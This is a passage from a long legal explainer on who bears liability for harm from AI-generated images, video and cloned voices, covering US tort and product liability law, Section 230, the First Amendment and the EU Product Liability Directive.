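# Who is responsible for harm from AI-generated images, video and voices: dividing duties among model developers, deployers and users

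## The supply chain of a synthetic image, video or voice, and who gets hurt

Synthetic media are images, video and audio that artificial intelligence generates or alters. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically depicts a real person, place or event. Synthetic media come from generative models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of pictures or recordings and produce new ones on request. Much of the output is harmless or useful. *From Principles to Practices* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2024) describes how the BBC swapped faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous so that people could speak without showing their own. Other people use similar technology to make nude pictures of women they know, or to phone a grandmother with an imitation of her grandson's voice.

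When an AI-generated fake injures someone, several companies and at least one individual have usually contributed to it. The United States divides responsibility among them mostly through tort law, the largely judge-made state rules on when one private party must compensate another. The European Union relies more on legislation, above all its AI Act of 2024. In both places, a court or regulator must first establish who did what, from collecting the training data to producing the fake, and who could have stopped it.

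### One fake image, from training data to the person in it

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the production of AI output into eight stages. Human works become data, data become training sets, and a developer trains a model on those sets. Someone may then fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller, specialised collection), someone deploys it in a service, and a user generates an output. Developers keep adjusting the system before and after its release. The paper is about copyright, and its chain more or less ends when the picture appears on the user's screen. Harm to the depicted person, the real person whose face, body or voice the fake imitates, usually starts at that point. *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation* (Bariach, Hogan and McBride, 2024) concludes that most harms arise when someone distributes a fake, since the person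 who generated it already knows it is fake.

A man might copy a colleague's holiday photographs from the web to make a nude picture of her. This is nudification, which means altering or generating an image so that an identifiable person realistically appears naked or with intimate parts exposed. Long before he types a prompt, a data collector has gathered millions of captioned pictures. The collector knows roughly what they show and can remove pornography, or pictures of children, though this takes labour and computing. It does not know whom users will later want to imitate. Some collectors are small research groups that could not pay a large court judgment.

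The model developer, the company or group that trains the model and decides what it can produce, has far more room to act. It picks the training data, tests the results and can teach the model to refuse. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can also screen requests and finished images. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as knowing their models' limitations but not how other people will use them. That is too generous for sexual deepfakes, which developers could have foreseen. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, and the press had covered the story by 2018. Training a model can also cost millions of dollars, and a company that can raise that much can usually pay for safeguards or damages.

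A fine-tuner may adapt a developer's model before it reaches the public. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a person can adapt an image model to one individual's face with as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a consumer-grade computer. The fine-tuner knows exactly whom the model imitates, but often hides behind a username and may have too little money to be worth suing. The operator of the site that hosts the model knows less about each file, but can see names, tags and download counts, and can easily delete a file. Civitai, one of the two sites examined in the paper, had a searchable "Celebrity" tag.

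The deployer is the company that offers a model to the public in an app, website or service. Until somebody does this, only technical experts can run the model. A deployer can inspect and block the prompt, any uploaded photograph and the result. Synthesia, an AI video company and one of Leibowicz and Cardona's cases, moderates clips when they are created, before they reach a social network. Critics say that moderating this early stifles expression and gives a few firms too much power over it. Cost also matters because, as Reed and colleagues point out, deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

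An app store does not normally see the individual images an app produces, but it can see how the developer advertises the app, and can refuse or remove it. Apple and Google own the two largest stores, so expense is a weak excuse for failing to do so.

The end user in this case knows the most. He knows who the woman is, that she has not agreed, and what he means to do with the picture, and he could stop. But *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that suits against users mostly fail, because victims struggle to identify them and users typically cannot pay.

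If he posts the picture, the platform where it spreads can learn of it from complaints and take it down. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute, shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post. Removal can also be incomplete. Shultz (2026) found in *Who Gets Deepfaked?* that Google still returned 47 results from a prolific deepfake site more than a month after the authorities had seized it. The colleague doesn't know about the picture until someone tells her, and she could have prevented it only by keeping every photograph of herself offline.

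The person who knows most specifically about the wrong usually has the least money, while the companies with money know about the danger only in general terms. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would hold developers liable because they profit from the tools and are best placed to make them safer. Reed and colleagues, writing about regulation, object to placing the whole burden on any one party because that party would then be responsible for matters outside its knowledge and control. How much this objection helps a particular developer depends a good deal on how its supply chain is built.

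### Three shapes of chain

In an integrated chain, one company group trains the model, runs the app and owns the social network where the pictures circulate. The leading example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Two Democratic attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). The group can pass complaints from the social network to the people who train the model internally, but its separate corporations may still argue about which of them is responsible.

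In a licensed-model chain, an app sends the user's prompt and photograph to another company's servers and gets a picture back. Both companies can catch a harmful request, but each may assume that the other has done so. Reed and colleagues add that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and that some risks come from the combination of technologies rather than from either firm's decision. For instance, a developer might allow artistic nudity while the app lets people upload photographs of strangers, and these choices together create a nudification tool even though each looks tolerable alone.

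In an open-weight supply chain, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone can run and change the model without the developer's involvement. A third party fine-tunes it, a hosting site stores the new version, and the end user runs it at home, where they can switch off the filters. The developer cannot see the misuse or recall the copies, but it did control the training data and the decision to publish.

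Hawkins and colleagues searched the records of Civitai and Hugging Face and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of about 2,000 variants they examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women, judging by the subjects' names. The sites' terms forbade sexual images of real people, yet the descriptions of many variants indicated that they were intended for making such images. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images themselves. Downloads are a poor proxy for harm because one download can yield thousands of pictures or none, and the count excludes variants that people trade privately.

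A single lawsuit can involve more than one kind of supply chain. *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (Huo, 2026) reports on plaintiffs who allege that people used tools from both SpaceXAI and Stability AI to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, the best-known family of open-weight image models. No court has yet found these allegations true.

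### The same roles under European names

American writers tend to use "deployer" for the company that makes a model available to the public. The EU AI Act uses the word differently, and a lawyer who confuses the two meanings can blame the wrong company. Article 3(3) defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Reed and colleagues call the Act's drafting unhelpful and use "deployer" for the company between the developer and the user.

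| Everyday role | Term in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider |
| Company offering an app under its own name on another firm's model (the "deployer" of American usage) | Usually also a provider, of the AI system |
| Business using the app in its work, such as an advertising agency | Deployer |
| Private person making a fake for personal reasons | Neither |
| Depicted person | Neither |

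The fourth row matters most in practice. A man who uses AI to make a nude image of a colleague for his own amusement has no deployer duties under the EU AI Act, so any liability must come from other laws.

### Who gets hurt, and how well anyone has counted

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) give the widest view in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They coded 499 incidents from two public databases by hand, recording whom each one harmed and what had gone wrong. Most incidents arose from the way people used the systems, and most hurt somebody other than the user. Li and colleagues acknowledge the sample's weaknesses: it covers text as well as images and sound, it depends on what people happened to report, and it misses harm that builds up slowly, because the databases record single events. Where a report left the outcome unclear, the coders assumed the worst case.

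The best data are on intimate images, but sources differ on whether men or women are victims more often. A team led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that 7 percent said someone had made, shared or threatened to release an AI-generated intimate image of them since they turned 18. The rate was 10.2 percent for men and 3.8 percent for women, though women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety. Women appear more often in counts of public material. Shultz audited 5,872 sitting members of the EU's national parliaments and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or one woman in 14 and one man in 500.

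Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what each method can detect. The survey counts threats, and images of a man who pays a blackmailer may never appear on a public website. It also misses the many depicted people who don't know what has happened to them. Shultz's audit finds only publicly visible material, includes people "associated with" that material as well as those it depicts, and covers politicians, whose photographs are easy to find. Neither figure gives the rate among women in general.

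The figures for children are even less reliable. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual imagery of themselves said it was fake or manipulated, according to *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery. That count covers only children who came forward, and it includes ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, but this doesn't measure the number of victims, because hundreds of students at a large school can hear about the same one.

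Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues cite a popular statistic, a 464 percent rise in deepfake pornography videos, but they give the period as "since 2019" in their abstract and as between 2022 and 2023 in their introduction. Anyone who relies on the number in a brief should check the underlying industry report.

Voice-cloning fraud usually has two victims, the person whose voice the fraudster clones and the person who loses the money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with $893 million in losses. That total covers more than deepfakes. About $632 million of it came from investment scams, in which criminals often use AI to write chat messages and sometimes use fake celebrity videos. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" calls, the category closest to voice cloning, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. AI-related business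 email scams, some of which also use cloned voices, cost just over $30 million. People aged 60 and over filed about one in seven of the AI complaints and bore almost two-fifths of the losses.

The FBI compiles these figures from complaints that victims choose to file, and it acknowledges that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The figures therefore tend to miss convincing clones. They also cannot be compared with earlier years, because the 2025 edition was the first to report AI losses separately (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). A single case can greatly affect the annual totals. Leibowicz and Cardona mention one company that lost $25 million to a deepfake scam.

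No comparable count exists for defamation or election deception. A defamatory fake damages the reputation of the person it depicts. Bariach and colleagues cite fake images of Pope Francis meeting "satanic priests", which fed conspiracy theories, and research on private individuals who had trouble at work or in finding work after being targeted by sexual deepfakes. An election fake harms the candidate and misleads voters, who rarely learn they were deceived and have nowhere obvious to complain. Incident databases record only fakes that somebody exposed, and they offer little evidence of how many votes a fake changed.

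### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care and failed to meet it, that the failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind. A court judges a company's conduct by asking what it knew when it released, for example, an image-editing feature, and what a reasonable company would have done with that knowledge. Any company in the chain can be negligent. The man who made the picture acted on purpose, so intentional torts, such as invasion of privacy, fit his conduct better.

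Under strict liability, a business that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts adopted the rule widely from the 1960s, partly because manufacturers can spread the cost of accidents through their prices. The claimant must still prove a defect, and if the alleged defect is in the design or warnings, the proof is often much like proof of negligence.

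A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a cracked neck on one bottle in a batch. It seldom arises with software, because every customer gets the same copy. A claimant might still allege one if the developer's safety filter failed to load on one server.

A design defect is a flaw in the plan for a product, so every copy has it. The obvious candidate is an image tool that makes fake nude images of strangers on request while working as its makers intended. Many states ask the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could have offered without making the product too expensive or too much less useful.

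A product has a failure-to-warn defect when it lacks adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. This category suits ladders and medicines better than deepfakes, because the person who requests a deepfake already knows it is fake and the person shown in it never sees the warning label.

She also never bought anything, which would once have ended her case. Nineteenth-century courts generally let people sue a manufacturer only if they had a contract with it. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court dropped that requirement for negligence. It ruled for a driver who had bought his car from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel made by another company collapsed. The Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), after a defective car crossed the road and struck another. The court reasoned that bystanders need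 more protection than buyers because they cannot inspect the product or choose a reputable maker, provided that the maker could foresee the danger to them. Most American states now allow bystander claims, and European product liability law has never required the injured person to be the buyer.

This reasoning fits a depicted person well, since she had no chance to inspect the model. Given the findings of Li and colleagues, a developer would struggle to call harm to non-users unforeseeable. The analogy is weaker for the type of injury, because the people in the other car suffered physical injuries in a collision, whereas a picture made by software may cause her humiliation, fear and lost work. Her right to sue as a bystander helps only if a court accepts that the software is a product and that product liability covers that kind of harm.

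## Whether product liability law covers the tool and the injury

American product liability law developed through cases about physical goods, such as exploding bottles and collapsing wheels. A claimant who uses it to sue the maker of an image generator must first persuade a judge that software can be a product and that the law covers her kind of injury. She must then overcome two defences that makers of physical goods rarely have, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Most American rulings on these points are decisions on motions to dismiss, in which the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give her a remedy. A claimant who defeats such a motion can go on to gather evidence, but she must still prove her allegations.

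### Is a model or an app a product?

The usual starting point is section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Electricity and other items can also qualify if people distribute and use them in much the same way as tangible goods. Services do not qualify. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but courts often consult this one.

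The claimant therefore has to argue that an image generator is analogous to physical goods. A company designs the generator once, offers the same version to millions of strangers and can spread the cost of injuries across its subscriptions, as a manufacturer does through its prices. But someone who uploads a photograph to a company's server and gets a picture back never takes possession of anything, which makes the transaction more like hiring a retoucher. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The analogy with goods is easiest to make for open-weight models, which people download and keep. Charging nothing does not in itself exempt a developer, since product liability has long covered free samples.

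Older cases about books make a product liability claim harder to win. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became gravely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their strict liability claim because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might also be a product.

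The most helpful ruling for claimants is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide following months of conversation with the app's chatbots. She complained about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about the app's design, which did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism and gave users no way to exclude indecent material. Judge Anne Conway accepted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, images or words as products, but held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

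She drew partly on a Florida trial court's decision about Lyft's app. A person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the complaint had nothing to do with the information the app displayed.

This distinction is harder to apply to an image generator, because the claimant objects to the picture itself. A developer will argue that a complaint about fake nudes concerns images, which are not products. The claimant's best answer is to plead the missing safeguard, such as a filter on nudity or a check for uploaded photographs of real people. Conway treated the inability to exclude indecent content as a design allegation, and a missing nudity filter is very close to that. The injury also happens differently from the way it did in the video game cases Conway cited. Those claimants blamed a game's ideas for inspiring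 somebody to kill, whereas a fake nude can hurt the woman in it without persuading anyone of anything.

Other courts have split over online platforms. According to Conway, a California state court said in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, but left open whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. Later that year, a federal judge in California allowed product claims over particular functions of social media platforms, reasoning that those functions were more like tangible goods than ideas or content.

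No appeals court is likely to review *Garcia*, because Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025 and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Whether a chatbot is a product is now at issue in a group of lawsuits over ChatGPT that California has consolidated. In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review notes that this would defeat the product claims if the court agreed.

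Claimants have also brought product liability claims over deepfakes. MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists defective design among Ashley St. Clair's claims. The class complaint in *Doe v. X.AI Corp* (2026) likewise describes Grok as xAI's product, but these are allegations. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California federal judge refused in September 2026 to pause or transfer a proposed class action over Grok's images, but that ruling was procedural. Congress could settle whether AI systems count as products by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill which would class them as such.

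A claimant who loses on this question can still sue for negligence, which doesn't require a product. Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. That reasoning applies equally to a service, although Florida's rule on duty is broader than those of many other states.

### Does the injury count?

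Garcia sued over a death, which product liability undisputedly covers, so her case does little to show whether it also covers the injuries that deepfakes usually cause.

The Restatement makes sellers liable for harm to persons or property. Under section 21, this harm includes economic loss only if the loss results from an injury to a person or from damage to property other than the product itself. A woman who loses her job over a fake nude loses wages, but that loss may not result from any bodily injury or property damage.

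It is also hard for her to recover for her distress. American judges restrict claims for carelessly caused distress because they have long worried that people can exaggerate it and that one careless act might upset an unlimited number of people. Florida courts generally require some physical impact. New York courts usually ask whether the defendant endangered the claimant's physical safety. California courts allow recovery for serious distress alone, but normally only if the defendant owed the claimant a separate duty, for instance because of a relationship between them, which a model developer does not have with a stranger in a photograph.

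She could still recover, because courts have long made exceptions to these rules for activities in which carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress, such as handling a corpse or delivering news of a death. A later Restatement, on physical and emotional harm, turns those exceptions into a general principle. Offering the public a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers seems to fit that principle at least as well as carelessly delivering news of a death, but a court would have to extend the principle to cover it. Her chances also improve if she has a diagnosed illness with physical symptoms.

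Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires no physical injury, but the conduct must be outrageous and either intentional or reckless. When the defendants moved to dismiss Garcia's case, the court dismissed only this claim, because she had not properly alleged outrageous conduct, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A company would come closer to that standard if it kept a nudification feature running after thousands of complaints.

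Defamation is the tort that covers harm to reputation, and courts are unlikely to let claimants avoid its requirements by relabelling the claim as one about a defective product. In *Starbuck v. Google* (2026), before the Delaware Superior Court, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault, among other things. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case in July. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage and left the novel questions about AI for later. The case concerns text, though, and a fake picture can be harder to fit into the tort. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that reaches somebody other than the claimant, so it does not cover a fake nude picture that a man makes of a colleague and keeps on his phone.

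The economic loss rule is an obstacle for fraud victims. Negligence law generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial loss, and a grandmother who wires $10,000 to someone imitating her grandson has lost only money. She can sue the caller for fraud if she can find him.

*Bouck v. Meta* nearly provided a way round this problem. Investors lost money in a penny-stock scheme after clicking on advertisements in which well-known business figures, such as Kevin O'Leary of the television programme *Shark Tank*, promoted an investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). They alleged that Meta's generative AI had produced some of the text and images. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California, Richard Seeborg, let the negligence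 claim proceed in March 2026 because the investors alleged that Meta had done more than fail to act. In June he dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal statute that bars many class actions under state law over false statements connected with buying or selling securities. Another judge of the same court followed that decision in July. The statute would not stop a claim over a cloned voice asking for bail money, but the claimant would still have only a financial loss.

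### Section 230 and the question of who made the picture

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Section 230 therefore does not protect a company that helped to create unlawful content, even if a user helped too.

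In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The flat-sharing site kept its immunity for a blank box where users could write what they liked, but lost it for a form that made them answer questions about matters such as sex and sexual orientation, which the claimants said was housing discrimination.

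The case against immunity for AI companies starts from the fact that no one else had made the picture before the model did. A writer in Reason argues that the chatbot is itself the speaker. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues from the statute's text that Section 230 covers information from third parties, not new output. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though not in a ruling.

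The companies can reply that a model only does what its user asks, since the user chose the victim, uploaded her photograph and typed the request. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that some courts excuse a company whose algorithm is "content neutral". A model that processes every request in the same way might qualify. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) takes an intermediate position, that neither the user nor the chatbot is solely responsible for the output. This position favours the claimant, because the statutory test is responsibility "in whole or in part".

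The companies' reply is stronger when the user, rather than the model, supplies the harmful content. A user who writes a false accusation and has a cloned voice read it aloud is the source of the lie, although the model adds the voice. But when a user uploads a picture of a clothed woman and the model returns a nude image of her, the model has supplied the part that makes the image unlawful.

Seeborg made much the same distinction in March 2026, when he decided *Bouck* and a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, on the same day. In *Suddeth*, scammers had used the claimants' likenesses to suggest that the claimants endorsed investments, and the claimants blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the advertisements. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims, because the scammers alone had chosen to misuse the likenesses and Meta's tools were neutral. In *Bouck*, the investors alleged that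 Meta's AI had written and illustrated the advertisements. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that it was "still the creation of Meta". He left the factual dispute over how much Meta had contributed for later, and because of the June dismissal, no court will resolve it in that case. Goldman suggests that one could read the March ruling as removing most new AI output from Section 230.

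Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes two other decisions on the limits of Section 230 immunity. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a court held that a platform keeps its immunity when it moderates posts with AI. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states denied immunity for a recommendation algorithm. The firm considers it unsettled whether the immunity covers generative tools. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that judges are increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity at the dismissal stage. Both firms advise technology companies, which gives their caution more weight.

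A plaintiff cannot avoid Section 230 by pleading a design defect if a user made the content. Goldman's *Section 230 Preempts Predator Access Claims Against Apple, Snap, and Verizon* discusses *Joan Doe v. Snap*, a 2025 Delaware case in which the court looked past labels such as negligence and design defect because a man had created all the material himself.

The same company can therefore be immune in one role and exposed in another. Lawfare notes that X can claim immunity when users post fakes they made elsewhere, but that Grok's own output on X is a harder case. Similarly, a site that stores fine-tuned models has a good claim to immunity for storing them, since its users supplied the files, but a much weaker claim if it runs those models and produces the pictures itself.

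Section 230's immunity also has an exception for intellectual property law, which can help depicted people because many states let people sue over commercial use of their name or face. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the appeals court that later decided *Anderson* let a newsreader proceed with a state-law claim over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property law, so whether a depicted person can use it may depend on where they file.

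### The First Amendment defence

Character Technologies argued that its chatbots' words were speech and that its users had a constitutional right to receive them. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights, but found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. They had compared the app to video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing that it communicates ideas as games do. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage, and left the question open.

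Free-speech advocates criticize the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis cursory. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, and that this protection would probably defeat most tort claims unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence.

The critics are probably right that developers will eventually persuade courts to treat some AI output as speech, especially pictures. Courts have long protected photographs and films, and somebody who generates a cartoon of a president is plainly expressing something. Some fakes would still be unlawful, because fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material have never had full protection. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have also upheld laws against sharing real intimate images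 without consent. A developer could object that a fake nude reveals no real private information, but it is hard to see why a fake image deserves more protection than a real one. xAI has so far failed to get Minnesota's nudification ban temporarily blocked, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports.

The defence is strongest for political fakes. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover for distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact and the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a court required a developer to block every realistic image of a politician, it would suppress a good deal of satire.

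### The European Union's answer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product, whether people install it or use it on a company's servers. The "service" label would therefore not help OpenAI in Europe. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so it covers defects in an image generator but not in the picture files it produces.

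Liability does not depend on fault and falls first on the manufacturer, and DataGuidance's *EU* notes that this includes developers of AI systems. A company that puts its own name on an app also counts as a manufacturer, even if the app runs on another firm's model. The model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or a fulfilment company if there is neither. A business that substantially modifies a model outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also becomes a manufacturer, which could include a commercial fine-tuner. Distributors and online marketplaces are liable only in limited circumstances, for example when a distributor fails to identify a liable company within a month of a request. End users are not among the parties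 who can be held liable.

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive. It covers death and personal injury, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Covington (2025) notes that, unlike under the old rules, claimants can recover for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount.

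The psychological harm must be medically recognised. The Directive's preamble refers to certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. A depicted person with diagnosed depression or post-traumatic stress disorder can claim for resulting losses, such as therapy costs and missed wages, and for pain and suffering to the extent national law allows. Someone who is humiliated and frightened but not ill cannot claim. The preamble also states that privacy infringements and pure economic loss do not trigger liability by themselves, so most victims of voice-cloning fraud are not covered.

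Other European laws may fill part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation allows compensation for non-material damage, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A photograph of an identifiable woman will usually be personal data, but she would have to show that the company she sues breached the regulation, not just that its tool was unsafe.

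Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but new rules make this easier. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* singles out the rules on access to evidence and the rebuttable presumptions. Once the claimant has made her case plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely. These rules would help most in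 claims over closed image models, since only the developer has the test results and filter settings.

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This exempts a student who posts a model as a hobby, but not a company that charges for its software or takes users' personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. If an app company builds a hobbyist's free model into its product, the company can be liable for defects in the model while the hobbyist remains exempt. It is debatable whether the exclusion covers image models whose licences forbid certain uses, as many do, because the Directive's preamble describes free and open-source software as something people can freely use, modify and redistribute.

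The Directive governs products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so as of early December no court had applied it. Earlier products stay under the old rules, but according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after that date can bring them under the new ones. This will matter soon for image models because they change often.

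Member states have until the same date to put the Directive into national law. Their laws may be stricter or more lenient only where the Directive allows it, though Jones Day expects national differences in interpretation. By June 2026 several countries, including Germany, Finland and Czechia, had published draft bills, but Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found many states making no progress. Delay would hurt claimants because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. Someone injured in a country that missed the deadline could ask its courts to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, or sue the state for failing to put the Directive into law. Lawyers will need to check the national statute and its start date before relying on these rules.

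### Which harms get through

For every harm in the table, it is arguable whether the tool counts as a product in the United States. In the European Union it does, unless the open-source exclusion applies. The table is for defendants whose own model generated the fake, so Section 230 is a doubtful defence throughout. Section 230 would usually make a company immune if it only hosted the fake.

| Harm | Does the injury count in US product liability? | How strong is the First Amendment defence? | Does the injury count under the EU Directive? |
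|---|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Unsettled | Yes |
| Diagnosed psychiatric illness from a sexual fake | In some states, often only with physical symptoms or danger | Probably weak | Yes |
| Humiliation or fear without a diagnosis | Rarely | Probably weak for sexual fakes | No, though data protection law may help |
| Damaged reputation | Usually no; defamation is the better claim | Strong for satire, weak for knowing falsehoods | No |
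| Money lost to a cloned voice | Usually no; the caller is liable for fraud | Weak | No |
| Voters misled by an election fake | No | Strong for satire, less certain for deliberate deception | No |

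## Testing the design: was there a safer version the company could have offered?

Even if a court accepts that an image generator is a product and that the law recognizes the depicted person's injury, she still has to prove that the generator was defective. A fake nude does not prove this by itself, any more than a cut finger proves that a kitchen knife is badly designed. In most American states, she has to identify a safer version that the company could realistically have offered. Much of the case is then a dispute between experts over what a filter would have cost, how many abusive pictures it would have stopped and how many harmless ones it would have blocked.

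### Who has to prove what

The usual test comes from section 2(b) of the Third Restatement. A design is defective if the maker could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and if leaving it out "renders the product not reasonably safe". Drawing on the Restatement's commentary, the New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction, adds that jurors compare the designs as a reasonable person would and that the alternative must make the product safer overall. A change that would have protected this claimant but endangered more people in other situations does not count.

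This comparison is the risk-utility test. Twerski and Henderson (2009) explain in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs* that when they drafted the Restatement, they wanted to put Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence into plain words. Under that formula, a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the size of the loss. They kept the word "negligence" out of the main text because many judges were attached to the language of strict liability. They reviewed the next decade of cases and found that in the great majority of states, a design claim reaches the jury only if the claimant offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design. They were judging the success of their own rule, so lawyers should check the current law of their state.

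A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer alternative design probably existed and that the defect was a cause of "personal injury, property damage, or death". A woman suing over a fake nude would therefore also have to persuade the court that her distress is a personal injury.

California law is much more favorable to claimants. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off the loader, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. His expert testified that the loader should have had outriggers, arms that steady a machine on uneven ground. The maker's expert replied that no competing loader with a similar reach had them. The jury found for the maker, but the Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had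 defined a defect too narrowly.

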